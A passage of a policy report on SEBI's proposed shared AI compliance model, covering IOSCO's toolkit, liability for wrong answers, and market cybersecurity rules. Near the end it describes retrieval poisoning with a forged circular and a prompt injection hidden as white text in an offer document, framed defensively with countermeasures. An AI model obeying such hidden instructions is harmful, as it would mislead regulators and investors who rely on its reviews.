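Pandey said the guidelines would follow recommendations from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators. In May 2026 IOSCO published a toolkit to help its members supervise firms that use AI. A shorter version for use during inspections, *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), describes the tools as non-binding and not exhaustive. The tools cover every kind of AI, from older machine learning to agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

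IOSCO's toolkit has three layers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). The first sets out broad areas that may need attention, to help supervisors decide where to spend their time. The second contains detailed tools and sample questions on governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. The third contains indicators for tracking how firms adopt AI, with methods for collecting the data.

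XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) lists tools that include an inventory of the AI systems a firm uses, a log of what those systems produce, and business continuity plans that allow for the failure of an AI system. A small broker's inventory might have only one line, for the proposed model. Its log would matter more, because without a record of the question, the answer and the date, the broker could not prove that the model's answer had misled it. If only the operator kept logs, brokers would need a right to a copy.

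The questions on suppliers are the most relevant to a shared model. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, discussed them in *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of the investment industry podcast IA talks AI. He said a firm should be able to show a supervisor how it chose the supplier, that it understood what it was buying, and that it monitors the model. A broker using the proposed model could explain its choice by saying that SEBI sponsored the model. It could not say much on the other two points unless the operator published test results and known errors.

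Nathanail also said that supervisors would always expect a human to be involved at some point in the process. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a blog post by ipushpull, which sells software to such firms. A person may decide everything, approve each step the AI takes, monitor it and intervene if necessary, or leave it to act alone. A broker that reads the model's answer and then decides what to do has much more control than one whose software applies the answer to every client account, with an employee looking at the results afterwards.

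IOSCO suggests that regulators gather market-wide information through inspections, regular talks with firms, and surveys on AI inventories, dependence on suppliers, and supplier concentration. If the proposed model became popular, such a survey in India might show that small firms depended most on a supplier sponsored by SEBI.

According to VCCircle, Pandey said in October that SEBI was implementing the toolkit to strengthen risk management and develop an "agile governance framework" for AI. Press accounts do not list the tools SEBI has adopted. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that IOSCO meant the toolkit to complement national frameworks, not replace them. Implementing it therefore creates no duties for Indian firms by itself. It will affect them when SEBI's inspectors start asking the toolkit's questions or when SEBI puts parts of it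 into the guidelines.

IOSCO wrote the toolkit for regulators that supervise other people's AI. It is much less useful for a regulator that also sponsors the AI.

### A wrong answer and who pays for it

The facts and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a broker may sell a client's pledged shares if the client does not add money in time, and SEBI has just lengthened the notice the broker must give from one day to two. A small broker asks the proposed model how much notice is required. The search software finds the old circular, which the operator has not marked as withdrawn, and the model gives the old notice period of one day.

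The broker sells the shares of 40 clients a day too early. Each client's shares are worth 200,000 rupees, and the price rises by 5% the next day. Each client therefore loses 10,000 rupees, for a total of 400,000 rupees. The loss is the same whether a client would have paid and kept the shares or had them sold a day later.

#### The broker

The broker has broken the notice rule, and under the 2025 regulation it is solely responsible for the output it relied on. Good faith is not much of a defence, because India's Supreme Court held in a 2006 case involving Shriram Mutual Fund that SEBI can impose a penalty for a breach without proving intent. When SEBI sets the amount, it has to consider any unfair gain, the loss to investors and whether the firm has committed the breach before, so an honest first mistake should bring a smaller penalty.

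Where the 1992 Act sets no specific penalty for a breach, the penalty ranges from 100,000 to 10 million rupees. Even the minimum would be a quarter of what the clients lost, but the money would go to the government, so the clients would have to claim from the broker, if necessary through the conciliation and arbitration system that SEBI set up for investors' disputes. They would have a strong case because they would only need to show that the notice was too short and what it cost them, which they could do without understanding how the model worked.

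#### The operator

The operator made the original mistake by leaving the old circular in the collection. Its liability depends on what kind of body it is. SEBI could inspect and penalise an exchange or a depository, although the 2025 rule concerns the AI a firm uses in its own business and may not cover a tool it supplies to others. SEBI would find it harder to act against a new company that isn't registered with it. It can give directions to anyone "associated with the securities market", which might include such a company, but a tribunal would probably have to decide.

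The broker could try to recover its 400,000 rupees from the operator. Its chances would depend mostly on the terms of use, and the operator of a free public service would probably exclude liability for wrong answers. The broker could not rely on India's consumer protection law, which excludes services supplied free of charge. It could sue for negligence, but it would have to persuade a court that the operator owed it a duty of care, and the legal fees might exceed the amount it lost.

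#### The builder

The company that trained the model is the least likely to pay. In this example the model correctly repeated the text it received, so the builder did nothing wrong. If the model had misstated the new circular, the operator might have a claim under its contract with the builder, but the broker would have no contract with the builder. If the operator had adapted an open-weight model, it might also have no claim against the original developer, because licences for such models usually exclude any warranty.

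The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper in October on how existing law divides responsibility when several suppliers contribute to an AI agent that acts independently, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The council is still taking comments on the paper, which has no legal force but may help a court or a contract drafter.

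#### SEBI

The 1992 Act protects SEBI and its officers from lawsuits over anything they do in good faith under the Act. Sponsoring a compliance tool is probably covered, since developing the market is one of SEBI's statutory duties. The protection would be less certain if SEBI knew about the outdated circular and did nothing, because the broker could then dispute SEBI's good faith.

So under present rules the broker would probably bear the whole loss, and perhaps a fine, for an error in a database it could neither inspect nor correct. Nathanail's reason for leaving responsibility with the firm is that the firm decides what data a model can use and what to do with it. She also compared an AI supplier to an outside valuer, whom an asset manager may use without handing over responsibility. Her argument works well for a large broker that configures its own system. It is weaker for a small broker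 using the proposed model, because the operator would choose the documents, search software and instructions, leaving the broker to decide only whether to trust the answer.

The rule still has an important advantage for clients, who chose the broker and may never have heard of the operator. If the broker could avoid liability by blaming the model, each client would have to pursue a technology company to recover 10,000 rupees.

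### SEBI as sponsor and judge

SEBI would have a conflict of interest if it sponsored or endorsed the model and then penalised firms that relied on it. In the case above, a SEBI official would have to decide how much to blame a model that SEBI had backed. The official could treat the broker harshly to avoid admitting a fault in the model, or leniently to keep other brokers using it. The broker could appeal to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which is independent of SEBI, but a small firm might pay a modest fine rather than the cost of an appeal.

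Under SEBI's existing informal guidance scheme, a firm can describe its situation and ask a SEBI department for a written opinion on the rules. The opinion doesn't bind SEBI's board, but an official has considered the facts and signed it. No official would review the proposed model's answers this way, though many brokers might give them the same weight because SEBI's name was attached.

A disclaimer would not fully solve this. If SEBI printed "this is not legal advice" under every answer, small firms would have to pay a lawyer to check the answers and could no longer afford to use the model.

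The conflict grows with the number of users. If 300 brokers received the same wrong answer about notice, SEBI would find it hard to fine them all. If it excused them, a broker that made the same mistake using a private company's software would reasonably ask for the same treatment.

### Possible remedies

None of the following is SEBI policy. They are options that SEBI's committee could consider, and several would work better together.

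SEBI could let a separate operator with its own board and budget run the model, much as the National Payments Corporation runs UPI under the Reserve Bank's oversight. SEBI could then investigate the operator with less embarrassment and order it to correct its records. SEBI would need clear legal power to do this, which could come from a new category of registration, for example. The operator would seem less independent if SEBI chose its managers or paid most of its costs.

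An outside auditor could test the model on questions with known answers and publish the error rate. Testing the affected questions on the day an amendment takes effect would have caught the outdated circular, which an annual audit would probably have missed. The operator could automate most of that testing. The auditor should also check whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the right rule.

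Human sign-off is hard to arrange because the sole proprietor who approves the model's answer is often the person who asked the question, and they asked because they did not know the rule. Checking the original text helps, but checking 20 answers a week for ten minutes each takes more than three hours. The operator's compliance experts could instead approve answers to the most common questions and withdraw them whenever SEBI amended the underlying rule. Brokers would then need to check only the answers to less common questions themselves.

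SEBI could also promise not to penalise a broker that had asked the model a clear question, kept the log, followed the answer and compensated its clients for any losses. The promise should not cover brokers whose logs show that they rephrased a question until they got the answer they wanted. To avoid favouring its own project, SEBI could extend the same protection to users of any private tool that passed the outside audit.

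The broker would still have to find the 400,000 rupees. The operator could buy insurance or collect a small fee for a compensation fund, but a shared model can cause many losses at once. If 300 brokers each owed their clients 400,000 rupees, the total would be 120 million rupees, or 24,000 rupees for each of 5,000 member firms. A fund of that size is feasible, though a large broker with few claims of its own might object to paying for others' mistakes. SEBI could limit the cost by capping each claim, but some brokers would then have to cover part of the loss themselves.

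## Cybersecurity and technology oversight of market institutions

When Pandey announced the proposed model in his October speech, he also described measures to protect the computer systems of India's market infrastructure institutions (MIIs). SEBI adopted one of them, a rule on MIIs' subsidiaries, on 1 December 2026. The measures would largely cover the model if an exchange or depository ran it, but would barely apply to it if SEBI or a new company did.

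### The cybersecurity framework

SEBI issued its Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF) on 20 August 2024. MIIs had had their own framework since 2015, and SEBI had later written similar ones for brokers, mutual funds, portfolio managers and others. CSCRF covers all of these firms and many more, including credit rating agencies and investment advisers. It sorts them into five categories, from MIIs at the top to the smallest firms, which mostly certify their own compliance.

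A firm has to identify its critical systems, control who can use them, keep logs, look for weaknesses and plan its recovery from an attack. Under SEBI's 2023 draft, every firm would need a cyber crisis management plan and would have to trace alerts to their root cause, according to Independent Directors Databank (2023). MIIs would also have to test their defences by red teaming. TaxGuru lists certification to the ISO 27001 security standard and a quarterly self-assessment among the draft's extra duties for MIIs.

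Outside auditors must check cybersecurity every six months at the largest brokers and at small and mid-size brokers that offer internet or algorithmic trading. For the half-year to March 2026, these brokers had to submit the auditor's report by 30 June and a report on how they had fixed any problems by 30 September, according to NSE. SEBI has an AI tool that reads cyber audit reports like these.

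In May 2026, after models such as Claude Mythos raised fears of faster attacks, SEBI set up a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai and issued an advisory. SEBI told firms to install security updates immediately and to use AI tools to look for weaknesses "where possible", according to Punjab Kesari's *SEBI sets up ‘cyber-suraksha.ai’ task force amid rising AI-driven cyber risks*. It also urged them to join market security operations centres, shared services that monitor small firms' systems for attacks around the clock. These centres are a precedent for the proposed model, since small firms already share a technical service they could not afford alone.

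### Subsidiaries of exchanges and depositories

An MII can move work to a subsidiary, and an attacker who breaks into the subsidiary may then reach the parent. SEBI published a consultation paper on this gap in September 2026, so the change was still a proposal when Pandey spoke. Under the final circular, all of a parent's technology and CSCRF rules will also apply to a subsidiary that meets any one of three tests, according to Webindia123's *SEBI extends technology governance and cybersecurity framework to subsidiaries*:

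- its activities contribute directly to the parent's domain;
- it handles data that the parent is required to handle;
- it shares infrastructure with the parent.

The rule takes effect on 1 April 2027. Clearing corporations owned by exchanges are MIIs themselves and stay under their existing rules.

An MII can ask SEBI to exempt a subsidiary that meets only the infrastructure test. Suppose an exchange owns a training company that uses the exchange's network but has no trading data. The exchange would have to show that the exemption did not weaken its overall resilience and that other controls, such as confining the training company to a separate part of the network, made up for the risk. Its technology committee and board would both have to give their views before it applied. A subsidiary that stored client orders could not get an exemption, however well it protected them.

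### The IT Resilience Index

On 24 August 2026, SEBI told market infrastructure institutions (MIIs) to calculate an IT Resilience Index, a score for the health of their critical systems, every six months. TaxGuru's *SEBI Introduces IT Resilience Index Framework for MIIs* (2026) reproduces SEBI's circular. The index has nine parameters with fixed weights, but a forum of MIIs had until 30 November to decide how to measure each one. The forum also has to set acceptable scores.

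The scores in this table are invented. Each parameter is assumed to get a mark out of 100, and the index is assumed to be the weighted average, which the forum has yet to confirm publicly.

| Parameter | Weight (%) | Mark, first half-year | Mark, second half-year | Points lost from the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 20 | 95 | 55 | 8 |
| Security | 20 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Integrity | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
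| Governance | 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Reliability and monitoring | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Business continuity | 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Modularity and flexibility | 10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Scalability | 5 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Others, such as incident handling | 5 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| **Index** | **100** | **85** | **77** | **8** |

Availability falls by 40 marks and carries a fifth of the weight, so the index loses 8 points. The same fall in scalability would lower the index by only 2 points. If availability were marked zero, this exchange would still have an index of 66, which might look tolerable to a board that read only the total. The forum could prevent this by setting a minimum for each parameter as well as for the index.

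How the forum converts downtime into a mark may matter more than the weights. A commodity exchange that opens for about 14.5 hours a day trades for about 1,800 hours in half a year. If the mark were the percentage of those hours in service, a four-hour outage would lower it from 100 to 99.8 and lower the index by less than 0.05 points.

MIIs must calculate the index automatically from their systems, so managers cannot adjust the result. If a figure needs manual work, the MII must first discuss it with its technology committee. The committee and the governing board then receive a comparison of the last two half-years and a list of repairs. SEBI has not required MIIs to publish the scores, so brokers and investors may never see them.

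MIIs also have to build an early warning system that detects when any of the parameters is getting worse. For example, if an exchange normally confirms an order in one millisecond and the time rises to three over a month, the system should alert engineers before traders notice. MIIs have been running a trial version of the index. The full version, including the early warning system, must be working by 28 February 2027. The first score will cover the half-year ending on 31 March, and MIIs have 60 days to calculate it.

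### The MCX outage

The Multi Commodity Exchange of India (MCX), the country's largest commodity derivatives exchange, had a four-hour outage on 28 October 2025, exactly a year before Pandey's speech. Monthly silver options expired that day, and traders who wanted to sell or hedge them had to wait while prices moved elsewhere.

Every client in the market has a unique client code, and MCX had set a limit on how many its system could process. A surge in trading pushed the number above that limit and trading stopped, according to Outlook Business' *MCX Disruption Due to Predefined Trade Limit, May Face SEBI Penalty*. There was no attack or equipment failure. MCX switched to its backup site, which apparently had the same limit, and trading resumed only at 1:25 pm.

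The surge was part of a longer rise. MCX's average daily futures turnover grew from 272 billion rupees to 644 billion in the financial year 2025-26, according to India Infoline's *Directors Report*. Higher gold and silver prices probably account for some of that growth, but an exchange growing this fast should check its limits often.

#### The penalty

The day after the MCX outage, Vaidya and Sahgal (2025) reported in *MCX glitch hits silver options traders, may attract stiff fine* that SEBI's circulars give an exchange 45 minutes to restart after it declares a disaster, and that MCX could face a penalty of 250 million rupees. Independent Directors Databank (2025) reported that SEBI was also concerned about how long MCX took to find the cause. No final penalty for this outage appears to be public.

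Penalties for smaller failures have been modest. MCX's clearing corporation paid 5 million rupees for a glitch on 23 December 2025, according to InvestyWise's *Multi Commodity Exchange of India Limited Disclosure of Financial Disincentive Transfer*. It paid the same amount for another on 28 January 2026, according to Whalesbook's *MCX Unit Fined ₹50 Lakh After Jan 28 Technical Glitch*. The December payment went not to traders but to the clearing corporation's own settlement guarantee fund, which protects the market if a member defaults.

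Brokers can lose far more. Angel One absorbed a 190-million-rupee loss from a disruption at MCX to protect its reputation, according to Rediff's *Angel One Takes ₹19 Cr Hit On MCX Trading Disruption* (2026). That is 38 times what the clearing corporation paid for either glitch. An exchange also has a commercial reason to avoid outages, since institutional investors check its outage history before they start trading there, as Business Today's *Trapped at the Terminal Where Even Your Stop Loss Won't Work* (2026) pointed out.

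#### Whether the new rules would have helped

In June 2026 SEBI proposed that an MII should act at once if any component of its systems used more than 75% of its capacity, according to The Pioneer's *SEBI mulls consolidating tech, cybersecurity norms* (2026). If a system could handle 1 million client codes, for example, engineers would have to raise the limit or adjust the software when the number passed 750,000. The rule would have given MCX some warning if it had treated the limit on codes as a component and measured it. An exchange that monitored only its processors and memory could have missed the problem.

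SEBI's disaster recovery rules of 3 December come closer to addressing the actual cause. Exchanges must stress-test order flows, database sizes and matching engines (the software that pairs buyers with sellers), according to IANS's *SEBI tightens disaster recovery norms for exchanges* (2026). The September proposal also mentioned table sizes and "other non-transactional components", which would probably include a list of client codes. A weekend test with twice the usual number of clients would have exposed the limit.

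The same rules require exchanges to check that their main and backup sites have matching configurations. Matching configurations prevent a switch to the backup from failing because someone updated only one site. They can also put the same bad setting on both sites, so a backup protects an exchange much better from a fire or a power cut than from a mistake in its own design.

Exchanges will also practise the switch in shorter drills, which must last at least four hours, including the switch itself, and take place on a non-working day. The drills used to last a full trading day, but exchanges told SEBI that this was cumbersome, according to IANS's *SEBI proposes tighter tech resilience norms for MIIs* (2026). The shorter drill is probably a reasonable compromise if exchanges use realistic volumes, though it may miss faults that build up slowly. Exchanges must also be able to recover missing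 trade records from the clearing corporations, which hold their own copies.

### Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

CSCRF requires every regulated entity to email SEBI within six hours of a cyber incident and to file a report on SEBI's portal within 24 hours. SEBI launched a new version of the portal on 17 August 2026. The new version uses a format from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, so a bank operating in several countries can describe an attack in the same terms to each regulator.

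Firms now report cyber incidents in stages, according to NSE's *Alignment of SEBI's Cyber Incident Reporting Portal with FIRE Format* (2026). A broker whose client database has been copied can report the theft before it knows how the intruder got in, add the cause later and close the report when it has fixed the weakness. This gives firms less reason to delay, but a six-hour deadline is still hard for a sole proprietor who discovers the problem late on a Saturday.

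On the same day, SEBI launched the Cyber Suraksha Portal ("suraksha" means security), where firms can find warnings about software flaws and lessons from past incidents, according to Business Standard's *Sebi launches portals to strengthen cybersecurity incident reporting* (2026). SEBI collects information through the first portal and shares it through the second. If one broker reports an attack that came through a common accounting program, SEBI could warn every other broker that uses the program.

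Pandey said at the launch that an incident could spread from one organisation through vendors and technology platforms. He also said the portals would work only if institutions used them to share information and respond promptly, according to IANS's *SEBI launches two portals to bolster cybersecurity, incident reporting across securities market* (2026). Firms have a reason not to report incidents, because doing so may lead SEBI to inspect them. SEBI does not appear to have published how many incidents firms have reported since the launch.

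### The technology roadmap and training

SEBI set up a working group in January 2026 to plan the long-term technology of market infrastructure institutions (MIIs). D. B. Phatak, a computer scientist, chairs the group, which includes the heads of MIIs' technology committees and representatives of brokers, according to TaxGuru's *SEBI Constitutes Working Group on Technology Roadmap for Market Infrastructure Institutions (MIIs)* (2026). The group's subjects include AI, cloud computing, supervisory technology (suptech) and quantum-safe systems, which use encryption designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

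The group grew partly out of SEBI's concern about outages. In December 2025 Pandey said SEBI was looking for common causes behind glitches at different exchanges, according to News Arena India. Another exchange could have a preset limit like MCX's that it has not yet reached, so a joint review is sensible. The group would also be well suited to decide what hardware a domestic AI model needs and which institution could host it, but SEBI has not publicly given it that task.

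SEBI also needs people who can run these systems. On 17 August it signed an agreement with Rashtriya Raksha University, a national security university, and the National Institute of Securities Markets (NISM), SEBI's training institute. They plan courses in secure software development and cybersecurity exercises, among other subjects, for regulators, police and firms, according to TaxGuru's *SEBI, RRU and NISM Sign Tripartite MoU for Securities Market Capacity Building* (2026). That day the three bodies also opened a five-day symposium at NISM, with participants from India and 15 other countries (NISM, 2026). The programme included attack simulations and practice in writing step-by-step plans for handling incidents.

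The planned training will also teach security engineers to use AI to analyze alerts. A large broker's monitoring software may raise thousands of alerts a day, most of them harmless. An AI tool could group a failed login, a new device and a large download into one case because they all involve the same employee. The engineer would then have to check the original logs, because the tool might connect unrelated events or classify a real attack as routine. Engineers with this training would also be useful to whoever runs the proposed model.

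### Security of the proposed model

SEBI has not said who would run the model, and most of the rules above depend on that choice.

| Operator | Would CSCRF apply? | Would the IT Resilience Index apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange or depository | Yes | Only if the model were a critical system, or fed or related to one |
| A subsidiary of an exchange or depository | Yes from April 2027, if it met one of the three tests and had no exemption | Probably on the same condition as for its parent |
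| SEBI | No, because CSCRF binds the firms SEBI regulates | No |
| A new company not registered with SEBI | Only indirectly, through the duties of the firms that used it | No |

A subsidiary is the least clear case. Answering brokers' questions about rules might not "directly contribute" to running an exchange. If the subsidiary used only public documents, it would not handle the exchange's data either. It might then meet only the infrastructure test, and the exchange could ask SEBI to exempt it, even if thousands of firms relied on the model.

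Any operator of the model would have to report many kinds of cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours, a rule that has applied to companies and government bodies since 2022. An MII would also have to include the model in its quarterly AI report, which SEBI's draft consolidated technology circular retains, but the report would not make the model secure.

#### If the model failed

An outage of the model would inconvenience an adviser, who could still read the rule on SEBI's website, but it would be more serious for a broker whose software used the model to check each order before accepting it. SEBI says its January 2026 rules do not penalise a broker for a glitch that does not affect its ability to serve clients. A broker would therefore probably avoid a penalty if it lost only its compliance assistant, but might face one if it had to stop trading.

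Demand could rise as suddenly as it did at MCX. If 5,000 firms each asked 20 questions a week, spread evenly over five eight-hour days, the model would receive about 0.7 questions a second. If SEBI then published an important circular and 3,000 firms each asked one question about it within ten minutes, the rate would rise to five a second, about seven times the normal load. An operator that had bought only enough hardware for an average day would leave most of those firms waiting.

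A second site would help with a power cut but not with a faulty update installed at both sites. The operator should therefore keep the previous version ready and test it in drills. It should also check the quality of the answers after each switch, since a model can give bad advice while running normally, and an availability index would not detect this.

#### If the model leaked data

The questions firms send to the model could be more valuable than the model itself. A merchant banker might ask which disclosures are necessary for an unannounced takeover of one named company by another, and anyone who stole that question could buy the target's shares before the deal became public. A broker might ask how to report its own breach of the rules. A break-in at the model's operator could expose the secrets of thousands of firms, rather than the one firm exposed by a break-in at a broker.

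If SEBI's Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework (CSCRF) covered the model's operator, the operator would have to protect the logs of users' questions, have its systems audited and report any theft of the logs to SEBI. If the operator were an unregistered company, each affected firm would have to report its own loss, and could do so only after the operator told it about the theft. SEBI could require the operator to notify users within an hour or two. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 would add duties if the questions contained clients' personal details, once the relevant provisions applied.

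SEBI's 2025 proposals would require firms to keep logs of their AI use for at least five years. These logs are safest if the model's operator does not hold them, so each firm could keep its own full log, while the operator kept questions for a few days and then deleted the names. A thief who broke into the operator's systems would find much less, but the operator would lose some of the detail it needs to investigate complaints.

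#### If someone fed the model false documents

An attacker could change the model's answers without touching its parameters. For example, an attacker who stole the password of an employee who adds circulars to the model's collection could upload a forged one telling brokers to pay a security deposit into a new bank account. When a broker asked about deposits, the search software would find the forgery, which would appear to be the latest rule. The model would quote it accurately and cite it, making the fraud more convincing because the broker could open what looks like an official document.

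CSCRF's access controls should make it harder for a thief to upload a fake circular with an employee's password, and logs would show who uploaded the file. A better defence is for SEBI to sign each circular digitally with a secret key. The operator's software would refuse any document whose signature did not match, so the thief would need SEBI's key as well as the employee's password.

Signatures cannot protect a tool that reads documents submitted by outsiders. A company could hide white text on a white page of its draft offer document, instructing the model to report that nothing is missing. A reader would not see the text, but the model might follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, does not involve breaking into anything, so access controls and intrusion alarms would not catch it. The operator could reduce the risk by removing text that a person could not see and by preventing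 the model from approving a document or sending a message without an official's agreement.

General duties to test systems and manage risks would arguably cover prompt injection, but an auditor using an ordinary security checklist could easily miss it. SEBI could add forged circulars and hidden instructions to MIIs' red-team exercises, and require the same tests of any other operator as a condition of running the model.
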